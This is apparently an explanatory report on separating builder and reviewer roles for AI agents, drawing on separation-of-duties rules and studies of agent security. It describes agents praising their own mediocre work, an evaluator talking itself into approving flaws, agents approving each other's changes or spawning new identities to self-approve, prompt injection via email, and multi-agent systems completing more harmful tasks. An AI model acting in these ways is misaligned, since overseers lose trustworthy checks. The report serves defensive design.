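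Song measured the overlap between two reviewers' findings by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. The overlap was 52.2% for separate sessions of the same model, Claude, and between 37% and 46% for different models. About half of the errors in the two Claude sessions' combined list therefore came from only one of them, while different models still had many findings in common.

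The overlap isn't a direct measure of independence, though. Two independent reviewers who each find 30% of errors would overlap by about 18% on average, while two who each find 60% would overlap by about 43%. Reviewers also tend to agree on errors that are easy to spot.

### Reviewers that make the code worse

A reviewer that edits code as well as judging it can make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), models wrote solutions to programming problems, and then the same model or a different one reviewed and revised them. Reviewing its own drafts improved the solutions of GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but made Claude Opus 4.7's worse.

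The paper suggests that Claude had already caught most of its errors while writing, which left little for a reviewer to find. Claude took 86.2 seconds per problem when working alone, and GPT-5.5 took 38.5. The times are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since a model can be slow for other reasons.

Individual cases show why the averages need careful interpretation. One draft passed after a reviewer removed formatting markers that had stopped the test from reading the program. This counted as a successful review, although the reviewer may have found nothing wrong with the program's logic. In other cases, a reviewer replaced a correct step with a faulty one or broke a delicate special case while tidying the code. A reviewer that returned only a verdict and a list of problems couldn't have done that damage directly, but the builder might still have acted on bad advice.

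Having each model review both its own work and the other's also gives a way to separate the benefit of a different reviewer from the benefit of a better one. Here are some invented results for the share of real defects found:

| | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote the code | 60% | 70% |
| GPT wrote the code | 66% | 68% |

A company that tested only Claude's code would see a 10-point benefit from a different reviewer. But GPT finds more defects on average (69% vs. 63%), so 6 of those points come from its ability. To find the effect of using a different model, compare the average when the writer and reviewer differ with the average when they are the same:

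(70 + 66)/2 − (60 + 68)/2 = 4 points

Each model appears once as writer and once as reviewer on each side of the subtraction, so differences in the models' overall ability cancel out. The test would have to use mistakes the models made themselves instead of planted ones.

### A builder and an evaluator at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran reported that Claude agents in a working system tended to praise their own work confidently when they judged it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst for visual design, where no test can determine whether a design is good.

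Rajasekaran therefore divided the work between three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed on the criteria for finishing it, and one stage had 27. If any of the evaluator's scores fell below a fixed threshold, the work went back to the generator with an explanation.

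Separation alone didn't make the evaluator strict. In early runs it would find real problems, then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal", and approve the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, found judgments that seemed wrong and revised its instructions over several rounds. Rajasekaran reports that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

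The full system and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, each built a tool for making video games. The single agent's games didn't respond to the player's input, while the full system produced one that was playable. The full system also cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison can't show how much the separate evaluator contributed, because it involves only one request and the full system also had a planner and a larger budget.

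The design experiments suggest that instructions explain part of the improvement. The generator and the evaluator received the same four criteria for good design. The generator's first attempts were better than attempts without the criteria, even before the evaluator had given any feedback.

The newer Opus 4.6 needed less help, so Rajasekaran removed the separate stages and had the evaluator check the program after it was built. The evaluator became unnecessary for tasks that the generator could already do reliably, but it still found important gaps in harder ones. In a music program that cost $124 to build, it found that the record button didn't record anything and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

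The evaluator could find such gaps because it used the program instead of relying on the generator's account of it. Zhu and Cai argue more generally that verification should compare the observed result with the objective, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded.

### Which separation the evidence supports

| Finding | Separation it supports | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One investigator searches less on both sides when pay depends on the decision | Separate rewards | Developers can often reward the evidence itself |
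| Bonuses for building draw effort from reviewing | Separate rewards or budgets | Models don't choose how hard to work as employees do |
| Models prefer their own output to better human work | A test or a human judge, and perhaps a different model | Other models may also favour AI output |
| Models correct errors in outside text that they leave in their own | Separate context | The models didn't reason before answering |
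| A fresh review beats a second pass in the same session | Separate context for repeated reviews | A single review in the same session did about as well |
| Fresh sessions escaped a narrow target | Separate context after long work | The effect was large on only one of three projects |
| Reviews by two different models found more than two by Claude | Separate weights | The other model may just be a better reviewer |
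| Anthropic's evaluator found gaps that its generator had left | Separate instructions and direct access to the program | No test isolated the evaluator |

None of these findings shows that the reviewer has to be a second agent. For the software company, the cheapest arrangement supported by some evidence is to clear the builder's conversation, load separate review rules and have the same model run the program itself. The company could then add a review by an equally strong model from another developer and count the genuine defects that only this reviewer found. It should compare that count with the number of new defects found in a second fresh review by the original model, since a repeat review would also find some.

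## Who may prepare a payment and who may approve it

Even a good reviewer can't protect the software company if the builder can merge its own code. Businesses have long dealt with this problem by having one employee prepare a payment and another approve it, so that nobody can send money alone. The practice later became formal rules in computer security. One rule stops anyone from ever holding both roles, which is like using two agents. Another lets a person hold both roles but use only one at a time, which is like using one agent with modes.

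### Three people for one cheque

Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, describes how a company pays a bill by cheque:

1. A clerk prepares a voucher and chooses the account that the money will come from.
2. A supervisor approves the voucher and the account.
3. A different clerk issues the cheque.

Stealing money this way takes the cooperation of two clerks and a supervisor.

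In 1987, Clark and Wilson named separation of duties as one of the two main mechanisms for preventing commercial fraud and error. The other is to let employees change records only through programs that keep the records consistent. But a program can't normally check whether the records match the outside world, for example whether a delivery arrived. Nash and Poland explain in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* that dividing the work between people checks this indirectly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls.

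### Two keys or fewer keys

Separation of duties is distinct from *least privilege*, the principle that people and programs should have only the permissions their jobs require, which limits the damage any one of them can do. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, list the two principles separately and describe separation as a lock that needs two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box. If different people or programs hold the keys, one accident or one dishonest key holder is not enough to open it.

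A company can follow either principle without the other. If a clerk's whole job is to prepare and approve stationery orders, giving the clerk only those two permissions satisfies least privilege, but the clerk can still pay an invented supplier. Requiring two managers to sign every payment satisfies separation of duties, even if each can also read personnel files they have no reason to see.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how far least privilege can reduce an agent's access. The test used office tasks from an imaginary company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, with riskier permissions weighted more heavily. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access it would have had with all 15. Adding a small model that predicted which permissions each task needed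 raised the reduction to 84.4%. But the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the 84.4% includes those wrongly withheld permissions.

Noyan also tested rules that ban dangerous combinations of permissions, which is closer to separation of duties. The rules added no measurable benefit when combined with the small model. Without the model, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the access in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan applied the rules before each task started, to all the permissions it might need, and concludes that a system should check such combinations while the task is running.

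### Static and dynamic rules

In *role-based access control*, an administrator assigns roles to users, and each role comes with permissions. A user who logs in starts a *session* and activates some of their roles in it. Ferraiolo et al. (2001) describe static and dynamic forms of separation of duties in a proposed NIST standard. Li, Byun and Bertino summarize both rules, as they appear in the 2004 US national standard, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*.

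Let *R* be a set of conflicting roles and *n* a number of at least 2. The rules are

static: |assigned(*u*) ∩ *R*| < *n* for every user *u*

dynamic: |active(*s*) ∩ *R*| < *n* for every session *s*

The static rule counts how many of the conflicting roles a user holds, and the dynamic rule counts how many are active in one session. For payments, *R* contains the preparer and approver roles, and *n* is 2. The static rule therefore prevents anyone from holding both roles, while the dynamic rule allows someone to hold both but not to have both active in the same session.

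Static separation is like using two agents, where the builder never has permission to merge code and the reviewer never has permission to write it. Dynamic separation is like using one agent with modes, which has the builder's permissions in one session and the reviewer's in another. Li and colleagues use almost the same example, a person who holds both a developer role and a quality-assurance role.

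They also argue that systems should be able to limit each session to one active role, as a mode switch does. This makes permissions easier to check. With ten roles, a security reviewer would have to examine ten sets of permissions, but if users could combine roles freely, there would be up to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. Mistakes also tend to be safer, because a user gets a new combination only if an administrator deliberately creates a role for it.

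The comparison with agents is inexact because Ferraiolo et al. define a user as a human being, so the designer has to decide what counts as a user. A builder and a reviewer on the same model can satisfy the static rule if each agent counts as a user, but they are one user in two sessions if the model does. Starting a second agent also doesn't guarantee separate permissions, since it may inherit some from the first.

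### A payment prepared on Monday and approved on Tuesday

The dynamic rule doesn't stop one person from preparing and approving the same payment in separate sessions. Suppose Tom holds both roles. On Monday, he logs in as a preparer and prepares payment 417 to a company he secretly owns. On Tuesday, he logs in as an approver and approves it. Each session has one active role from *R*, and the rule forbids only two or more, so Tom can steal the money without breaking the rule.

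Ferraiolo et al. justify the dynamic rule mainly by least privilege, because the rule removes a permission once the user no longer needs it. They intend the rule for roles that are harmless separately but risky when active at the same time. But preparing and approving the same payment is risky even when the two steps are a week apart.

An agent with modes can have the same problem. Clearing the conversation before a review stops the builder's reasoning from influencing the reviewer, but it also starts a new session. The agent could then approve its own code, with nothing in its context to show that it wrote it.

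### A rule that follows the payment

A rule closes the gap if it depends on what has already happened to the payment instead of which roles are active. Nash and Poland propose one with two conditions. User *u* may carry out step *t* on payment *p* if

*t* ∈ permitted(*u*) and *u* ∉ history(*p*)

Tom may carry out a step on a payment only if he has permission for that type of step and has not carried out any other step on that payment. On Tuesday, the history of payment 417 already contains Tom's name, so the system refuses his approval.

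Sandhu stores this history in the voucher itself. The voucher starts as a list of who may do each step, and names replace the roles as people complete the steps:

| Step | New voucher | After preparation | After approval | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Any clerk | Tom | Tom | Tom |
| Approve | Any supervisor | Any supervisor | Dick | Dick |
| Issue | Any clerk | Any clerk | Any clerk | Harry |

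If Tom tries to issue the cheque after Dick approves it, the system rejects the attempt because Tom's name is already on the voucher. Harry can issue it.

Sandhu calls this rule "dynamic", but the later standards use that word for the session rule, so *history-based* is a clearer name. The next table compares the three rules for someone who wants to prepare and approve payments.

| Rule | Both steps on one payment, same session | Both steps on one payment, different sessions | Steps on two different payments, same session |
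|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Dynamic | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| History-based | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The dynamic rule is therefore too weak in one case and too strict in another. The history-based rule lets Tom prepare one payment and approve another, which wouldn't help him steal money on his own.

Nash and Poland argue that businesses need this flexibility. An idle purchasing officer might help enter a backlog of invoices, as long as somebody else verifies them. When a rule stops work because only one authorised person is in the office at lunchtime, employees borrow passwords to get round it. Nash and Poland propose that another authorised employee sign for the earlier step and take responsibility for it, so that whoever did that step can also do the next one.

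AI agents could get around a rule that different parties must prepare and approve a payment, because a program can create a new agent in seconds. If the agent that prepared a payment could create a second agent with a new identity and have it sign the approval, the history would show two names for one party. It would be safer to count an agent and every agent it creates as the same party.

A voucher goes through about a dozen steps at most, so its history is short. An account may have hundreds of entries, and the company would run out of clerks if each entry needed a different clerk. In Sandhu's design, an account changes only as a side effect of completing a voucher. The software company could treat each code change like a voucher and the main program like an account. The main program would then change only when a code change had completed all its steps.

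Sandhu also argues that when programs make the decisions, three separate programs should prepare, approve and issue the payment, and no programmer should be able to change all three. Some people at the time argued that one program could do all three steps, as long as its programmer didn't use it. For the software company, Sandhu's rule would mean that nobody could edit both the builder's and the reviewer's instructions. Otherwise, one employee could tell the builder to add a hidden flaw and the reviewer to ignore it.

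### Four roles around a language model

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested the idea on an agent that can run commands and change files on a computer. The system divides each action between four roles:

- The *planner* proposes an action.
- The *policy gate* allows it, denies it or asks for a person's approval.
- The *executor* checks the approval again and carries out the action.
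- The *auditor* reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The policy gate is an ordinary program that applies a file of 17 rules to each proposed action. Its decision does not depend on which model proposed the action. The main division is therefore between a model and a program, not between two agents.

Jing tested several versions of the system with 117 dangerous commands written in ways meant to get past its rules:

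| Version | Successful attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 115 | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| The full four-role system | 36 | 30.8% |
| The full system and a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits what a program can change. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the four roles. Those 27 are about a quarter of the 106 attacks that all the protections stopped. This share depends on the order in which the protections were added, because the sandbox might also have stopped some attacks that the gate stopped first. A sandbox is an example of least privilege, so separation of duties doesn't account for the whole fall from 98.3% to 7.7%.

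The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 with usable results (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck. For those 66 attacks, the simulation predicted a rate of only 3.0%, and none of the attacks it predicted would succeed did. In another test, Jing ran 88 attacks with and without the real sandbox, which blocked 45 that succeeded without it.

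The system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The gate refused none of them. All six refusals happened because the gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox did not. Matching their folder permissions more closely could therefore reduce these refusals without weakening the separation of roles.

### Changes after approval

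A supervisor's signature does little good if the clerk can change the amount afterwards. An early version of Jing's system had a similar flaw, because approvals covered an action's description but not the exact file that would run. Jing fixed this by storing a digital fingerprint of the file with the approval and checking it again just before the file ran. In tests of tampering after approval and misuse of approvals, this check raised the share of attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

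Another version accepted the same approval more than once, so Jing made each approval valid for a single use. Tests that ran the attacks exposed both flaws, which design reviews had missed. The software company should likewise make each approval apply to one exact version of the code, and cancel the approval if the builder changes anything.

A history-based rule also needs a complete history. Jing's log lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did, until a file lock fixed the problem. If the record naming the builder were lost, the builder could approve its own change.

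### Telling a model to ask first

A simpler option is to tell the agent to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to three models, then asked each to decide on 150 cases five times. They permitted 78.1% of openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of disguised ones. The next table compares each model's majority decision on each case with the four-role system's results.

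| System | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, instruction only | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, instruction only | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra, instruction only | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Four roles and a sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The models also gave inconsistent answers. All five decisions agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, even at the setting that should produce the least variation.

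In these results, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that the agent would grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its decisions across all the cases, and a person might have said no to the dangerous ones. The figures therefore show that telling an agent to ask for approval achieves little if it can also grant that approval, but they don't measure how often the models failed to ask.

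The same assumption applies to the four-role system, so a careful human approver might have stopped some of the remaining attacks too. The models and the system were tested on different numbers of cases, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, the gap between 7.7% and at least 89.8% is too large to be easily explained by the choice of cases.

### A planner that never reads the email

Separation can also protect an agent from *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The danger comes from combining text that a stranger can write with the authority to act in one context. Labelling the text as untrusted doesn't reliably help, because models can treat one role's text as another's.

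In 2023, Simon Willison described the *dual-LLM pattern*, in which a privileged model sees only the user's instructions and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, develops the idea further. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that in CaMeL the agent first writes its plan as a program, which ordinary security tools can analyse. A special interpreter then runs the program and enforces rules about how it may use each piece of data.

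Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in the latest email from a supplier. A system of this kind could handle the request as follows:

1. The planner writes a program that finds the email, gets the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. The reader opens the email and returns those two values.
3. The interpreter checks that the account is on the company's list of approved suppliers.
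4. If it is, the interpreter makes the payment.

If the email also contains an instruction to send out the customer list, the planner never receives it and the reader has no tool for sending anything. The email could still cause the reader to return the wrong amount, so the company might need a limit on payments or a person to check large ones.

The planner and the reader can run on the same model, since the protection comes from their separate contexts and permissions. An ordinary mode switch would not be enough, because the email would stay in the conversation when the agent regained its tools.

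The system can't complete some tasks, because the planner has to decide what to do before the material is read. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, finds while reading that it depends on another issue, and decides to summarise both. A planner that never reads the issue could do this only if its program already included a step for following such links. A request to "do whatever the client's email asks" is harder still, because the email has to determine the plan. How much this limits a company depends on how many of its tasks have steps that become clear only along the way.

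Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose a related division for personal assistants. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent, gives it only the data that the task needs and shuts it down afterwards. An agent booking a flight might get the travel dates but not the user's medical history. A hidden instruction could still take over the temporary agent, but the agent would have little data to leak, and the instruction's influence should end with the task. The system also filters the temporary agent's answer, which could otherwise carry the instruction back to the permanent agent.

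### Why a program has to enforce the division

Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authorise payment messages. A clerk typed in the payment, and two officers from separate teams approved it with their passwords. The device then produced an eight-digit code that showed the message was genuine. Someone might persuade one officer to approve a bad payment, but the device would not produce the code without the second officer's approval.

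A language model can't enforce a rule in this way. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − 0.99ᵏ

That is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed sooner. Nobody can prove that a model will always follow a rule, though engineers can sometimes prove this about a simple program.

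A program can enforce only written rules. "Nobody may approve their own change" is easy to write as a rule, but "reject code with serious defects" calls for judgment. A model can therefore review the code, but a program should check who wrote the change, who approved it and whether the approved version is the one about to run. Programs also make mistakes, as shown by the 30.8% of attacks that got past Jing's four roles. The gate, its rules and the log must also be kept where the agent can't change them.

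### Agents that approve one another

Even a history-based rule can fail if agents control both sides of an approval. One agent could write change A and approve change B, while another writes B and approves A. Neither would have approved its own work, but they could let each other's changes through without a proper review. Jing cites an industry analysis's claim that people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other".

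People can also collude. Ferraiolo et al. say that organisations make this less likely by giving separate tasks to people with different skills or interests. Copies of one model have the same skills and may have the same blind spots. A misleading comment in the code that persuades the builder might also persuade the reviewer, even if the two don't collude. Jing's experiments didn't cover collusion between agents, so they don't show how often it would happen.

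In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that checking each agent's permissions separately can miss what agents are able to do together. Suppose one agent can't read the payroll but can approve other agents' requests to read it, and a second agent can read it once it has approval. Neither agent's permissions look alarming, but if the two can message each other, they can get the payroll data together.

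To find such combinations, Parisel draws a map of which agents could influence which others. The map links one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can communicate directly. It treats every communication channel as two-way, because an agent that receives a task can send instructions back in its answer. It leaves out links whose potential impact is below a threshold set by the company. The company can then look for groups of connected agents whose combined permissions would let them approve and carry out a sensitive action. The map shows only possible influence, not whether any agent has used it.

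The builder can always influence the reviewer, because the reviewer has to read the builder's code. The company can't prevent that, but it can require more than the reviewer's approval before releasing an important change. The release server could also require the change to pass a test suite that neither agent can edit, or require approval from a person who has seen the results. If the company runs only one agent with modes, the second approval has to come from the tests or a person anyway, because the agent's own name is already in the history of the change.

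## When dividing the work makes the system worse

Separation of duties divides work so that no party can do harm alone. But if each party handles only a piece of the job, they may all fail to notice that the whole job is harmful. Dividing the work also uses extra tokens and time, and information can go missing whenever one agent passes work to another.

### Harmful requests to one agent and to several

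*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether dividing the work changes how a system responds to harmful requests. It compares a standalone agent with 12 multi-agent designs on web browser, coding and desktop computer tasks. The requests were the same for every design, and the main tests used GPT-4o.

In some designs, a coordinator passed work either to a single executor or to two, three or four specialists with different tools. Two other designs had four specialists and no coordinator. The specialists worked either in a chain, each passing its output to the next, or as peers who all communicated with one another. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that each system completed and its success on harmless ones.

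| Design | Browser, harmful | Browser, harmless | Code, harmful | Code, harmless | Desktop, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator, one executor, step by step | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator, two specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator, four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
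| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists as peers | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |

In the browser, handing the work to one executor did not make the results worse and may have improved them. But dividing it between two specialists nearly quadrupled the share of harmful tasks completed, and refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to 40%.

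In the coding tests, all 12 divided systems completed more harmful tasks than the standalone agent. Later agents refused some of the requests that got through planning, but not enough to make up the difference. The chain completed the most harmful tasks, even though its four agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code, so having a reviewer did not prevent the harm.

The desktop results are weaker evidence. They cover only 44 harmful requests, so 4.5% is two requests. If partly completed harm also counts, the standalone agent did something harmful in 22.7% of cases, at least as often as 11 of the 12 divided systems.

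Hagag and colleagues stress that the browser specialists were more dangerous but also better at harmless tasks. The improvement was one or two tasks out of 42. In the coding tests, the specialists under a coordinator were more dangerous and worse at harmless tasks.

The harm from dividing the work depended heavily on the model. In the browser, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful tasks in any design, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. Qwen3-VL completed 9% alone and 40% with two specialists. Strong safety training can therefore prevent most of this harm, at least in the browser.

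### Nobody judges the whole request

Hagag and colleagues attribute the damage to a "responsibility gap", in which the coordinator divides the request without judging whether it is safe and each specialist receives a narrow instruction that looks harmless. Peers all have the full goal, so any of them can refuse, which might explain their low rate in the browser.

Sharing a record of everyone's actions and reasoning mostly didn't help, which suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation. With a coordinator and four specialists, the share of harmful tasks completed rose from 31% to 33% in the browser and from 17.5% to 23.8% in the coding tests. Among the peers, it fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the coding tests but rose from 13.6% to 18.2% on the desktop. Perhaps an agent with a narrow job doesn't use a shared record to judge the whole task unless instructed to.

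The browser specialists also had different tools, as the principle of least privilege recommends. But limiting what each agent can do doesn't remove the need to judge what the agents are doing together.

One remedy is to have a single component judge the full request before it is divided and the full result before it is released. The study did not test monitors or policy checks, so it can't show how well this would work. The software company could at least try it, because it controls all its agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that when agents belong to several organisations, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can reach.

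The company's reviewer would also need to see the original request, because without it a reviewer might approve well-written code for a feature nobody should build. In Song's experiment, however, seeing the request did not help reviewers find planted errors.

### What coordination costs

In *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026) describe the ordinary problems with dividing work between agents. Handovers can leave things out or be misunderstood, and an early error can spread to later agents. They therefore prefer a single agent whenever it solves the task equally well.

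*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a December 2025 study by Google and MIT researchers, measured some of these drawbacks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently, and a program joined their outputs without checking them. In the other three, the agents had a coordinator, discussed the task as peers, or did both.

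| | Single agent | Independent | Peers | Coordinator | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Success per token, relative to single agent | 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Teams with a coordinator took almost four times as many turns to complete about the same share of tasks. The time taken would increase by less than that if the agents worked in parallel.

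The study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, only 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4%.

A coordinator can also catch errors. Agents left out information they needed in 8.3% of cases under a coordinator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures occurred in 12.4% of cases when a team combined a coordinator with discussion between peers, and in 1.8% when it had only a coordinator.

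### Single agents and teams at equal budgets

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses an example from a study by Choi and colleagues to show how unequal budgets can make a team look better than it is. A debate between five agents was correct 71.5% of the time, while a majority vote on the answers they gave before the debate was correct 74.7% of the time and used fewer tokens. Debate seems to help when it is compared with a single answer, which was correct 67.0% of the time.

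Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the same test to nine published studies. Eight of them compared teams with repeated sampling or a single agent with a matched budget, and teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. In 74% of the comparisons, teams did not score higher. Where some resource was explicitly matched, the gap was 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average can't show how often teams help in general.

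One of the nine is the equal-budget comparison that Zhu and Cai cite in their survey. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of team, giving each the same limit on reasoning tokens, on questions that require combining several facts. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

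| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Workers in sequence | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

One hundred tokens were too few for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by at least 3 points. At 10,000, the debating team and the team with parallel roles had nearly caught up.

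Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Write *I*(*Y*; *C*) for the amount that *C* reveals about *Y*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

because a message made from *C* can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The best possible reader of *C* will therefore do at least as well as the best possible reader of *M*.

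Real models use their context imperfectly, so a team could still do better if its messages made the useful parts easier to find. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the context with random tokens. The single agent did better than the workers in sequence when they replaced 30%, but worse when they replaced 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead.

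The experiment covered only text questions that needed no tools. The budgets were also upper limits, and the single agent often used fewer tokens than the teams did.

### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

The averages in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* hide large differences between tasks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
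|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could study news and regulation, another could study company filings, and a third could study the effect on operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team of three assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

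The study reports matching the total number of reasoning tokens, but its figures for success per token imply that teams with a coordinator used about three times as many tokens as single agents. The extra tokens might therefore explain some of the gain in finance, but they would less easily explain the losses in Minecraft.

The researchers also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent completed more than about 45% of tasks. This is a rough guide at best. Agents working as peers outperformed a single agent that already scored 62.9% on office tasks, while adding a coordinator reduced performance on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored 34.4%. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, since a team will probably fail to match a single agent's lucky score. On two of the six task sets, each combination of model and design had only 20 tasks.

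### Agents divided by role name

deVadoss's paper on enterprise agents compares a single agent that has a broad prompt with a swarm of 32 agents that have separate roles but no clear limits on what each may do. The single agent achieved "safe success" on 45.2% of tasks, meaning that it finished them without breaking a policy or corrupting its memory. The swarm achieved it on 23.1%, and averaged 6.25 handovers per task, compared with 1.01 for the single agent.

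These figures come from a simulation, not from tests of actual agents. A formula sets the probability of success on each task and subtracts a penalty for every handover, so a design with more handovers does worse unless something else offsets the penalty. The result therefore illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. The multi-agent design that deVadoss recommends scored 70.6% in the same simulation with about two handovers per task, because the formula also rewards features such as clear contracts and independent checks.

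### A break-even point

Here is a way to compare the benefit of separation with the loss at each handover, using invented numbers. Suppose a new feature succeeds only if the builder writes it correctly and the reviewer then gives the right verdict. A separate agent does each job correctly 90% of the time. An agent that shares both jobs does each one correctly 85% of the time, so interference is 5 points. The shared agent succeeds on

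0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72.3%

of features. With separate agents, the handover also has to go well. If it loses something essential with probability *h*, they succeed on

0.90 × 0.90 × (1 − *h*) = 81% × (1 − *h*)

The two arrangements perform equally well when *h* is about 10.8%. Separation does better if one handover in 20 fails (77.0%) and worse if one in five fails (64.8%).

For a job with *k* stages, where a separate agent gets each stage right with probability *a* and a shared agent with probability *s*, there are *k* − 1 handovers. The break-even loss at each one is

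*h** = 1 − (*s*/*a*)^(*k*/(*k* − 1))

| Stages | Handovers | Break-even loss, 5 points of interference | Break-even loss, 1 point of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10.8% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 6.2% | 1.2% |

Longer chains need more reliable handovers because they have more handovers per stage. When interference is small, even rare handover failures cancel the benefit of dividing the work.

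The cost of tokens and delay also matters. If each failed feature costs the company $100, raising the success rate from 72.3% to 77.0% saves about $4.70 per feature attempted. Using separate agents is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to the cost of each attempt.

The example assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them. A real reviewer may catch the builder's mistake or ask for missing information, so separation may work better than the example suggests. The calculation also applies to a single agent that clears its context between modes, because its review mode starts from a handover too.

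### Needless division and necessary division

All of this counts against dividing work without a reason, but it is a weaker objection when the agents hold different information. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared groups against independent agents that used the same number of tokens. When every agent saw the same information, debate, a shared message board and a coordinator all failed to beat a majority vote.

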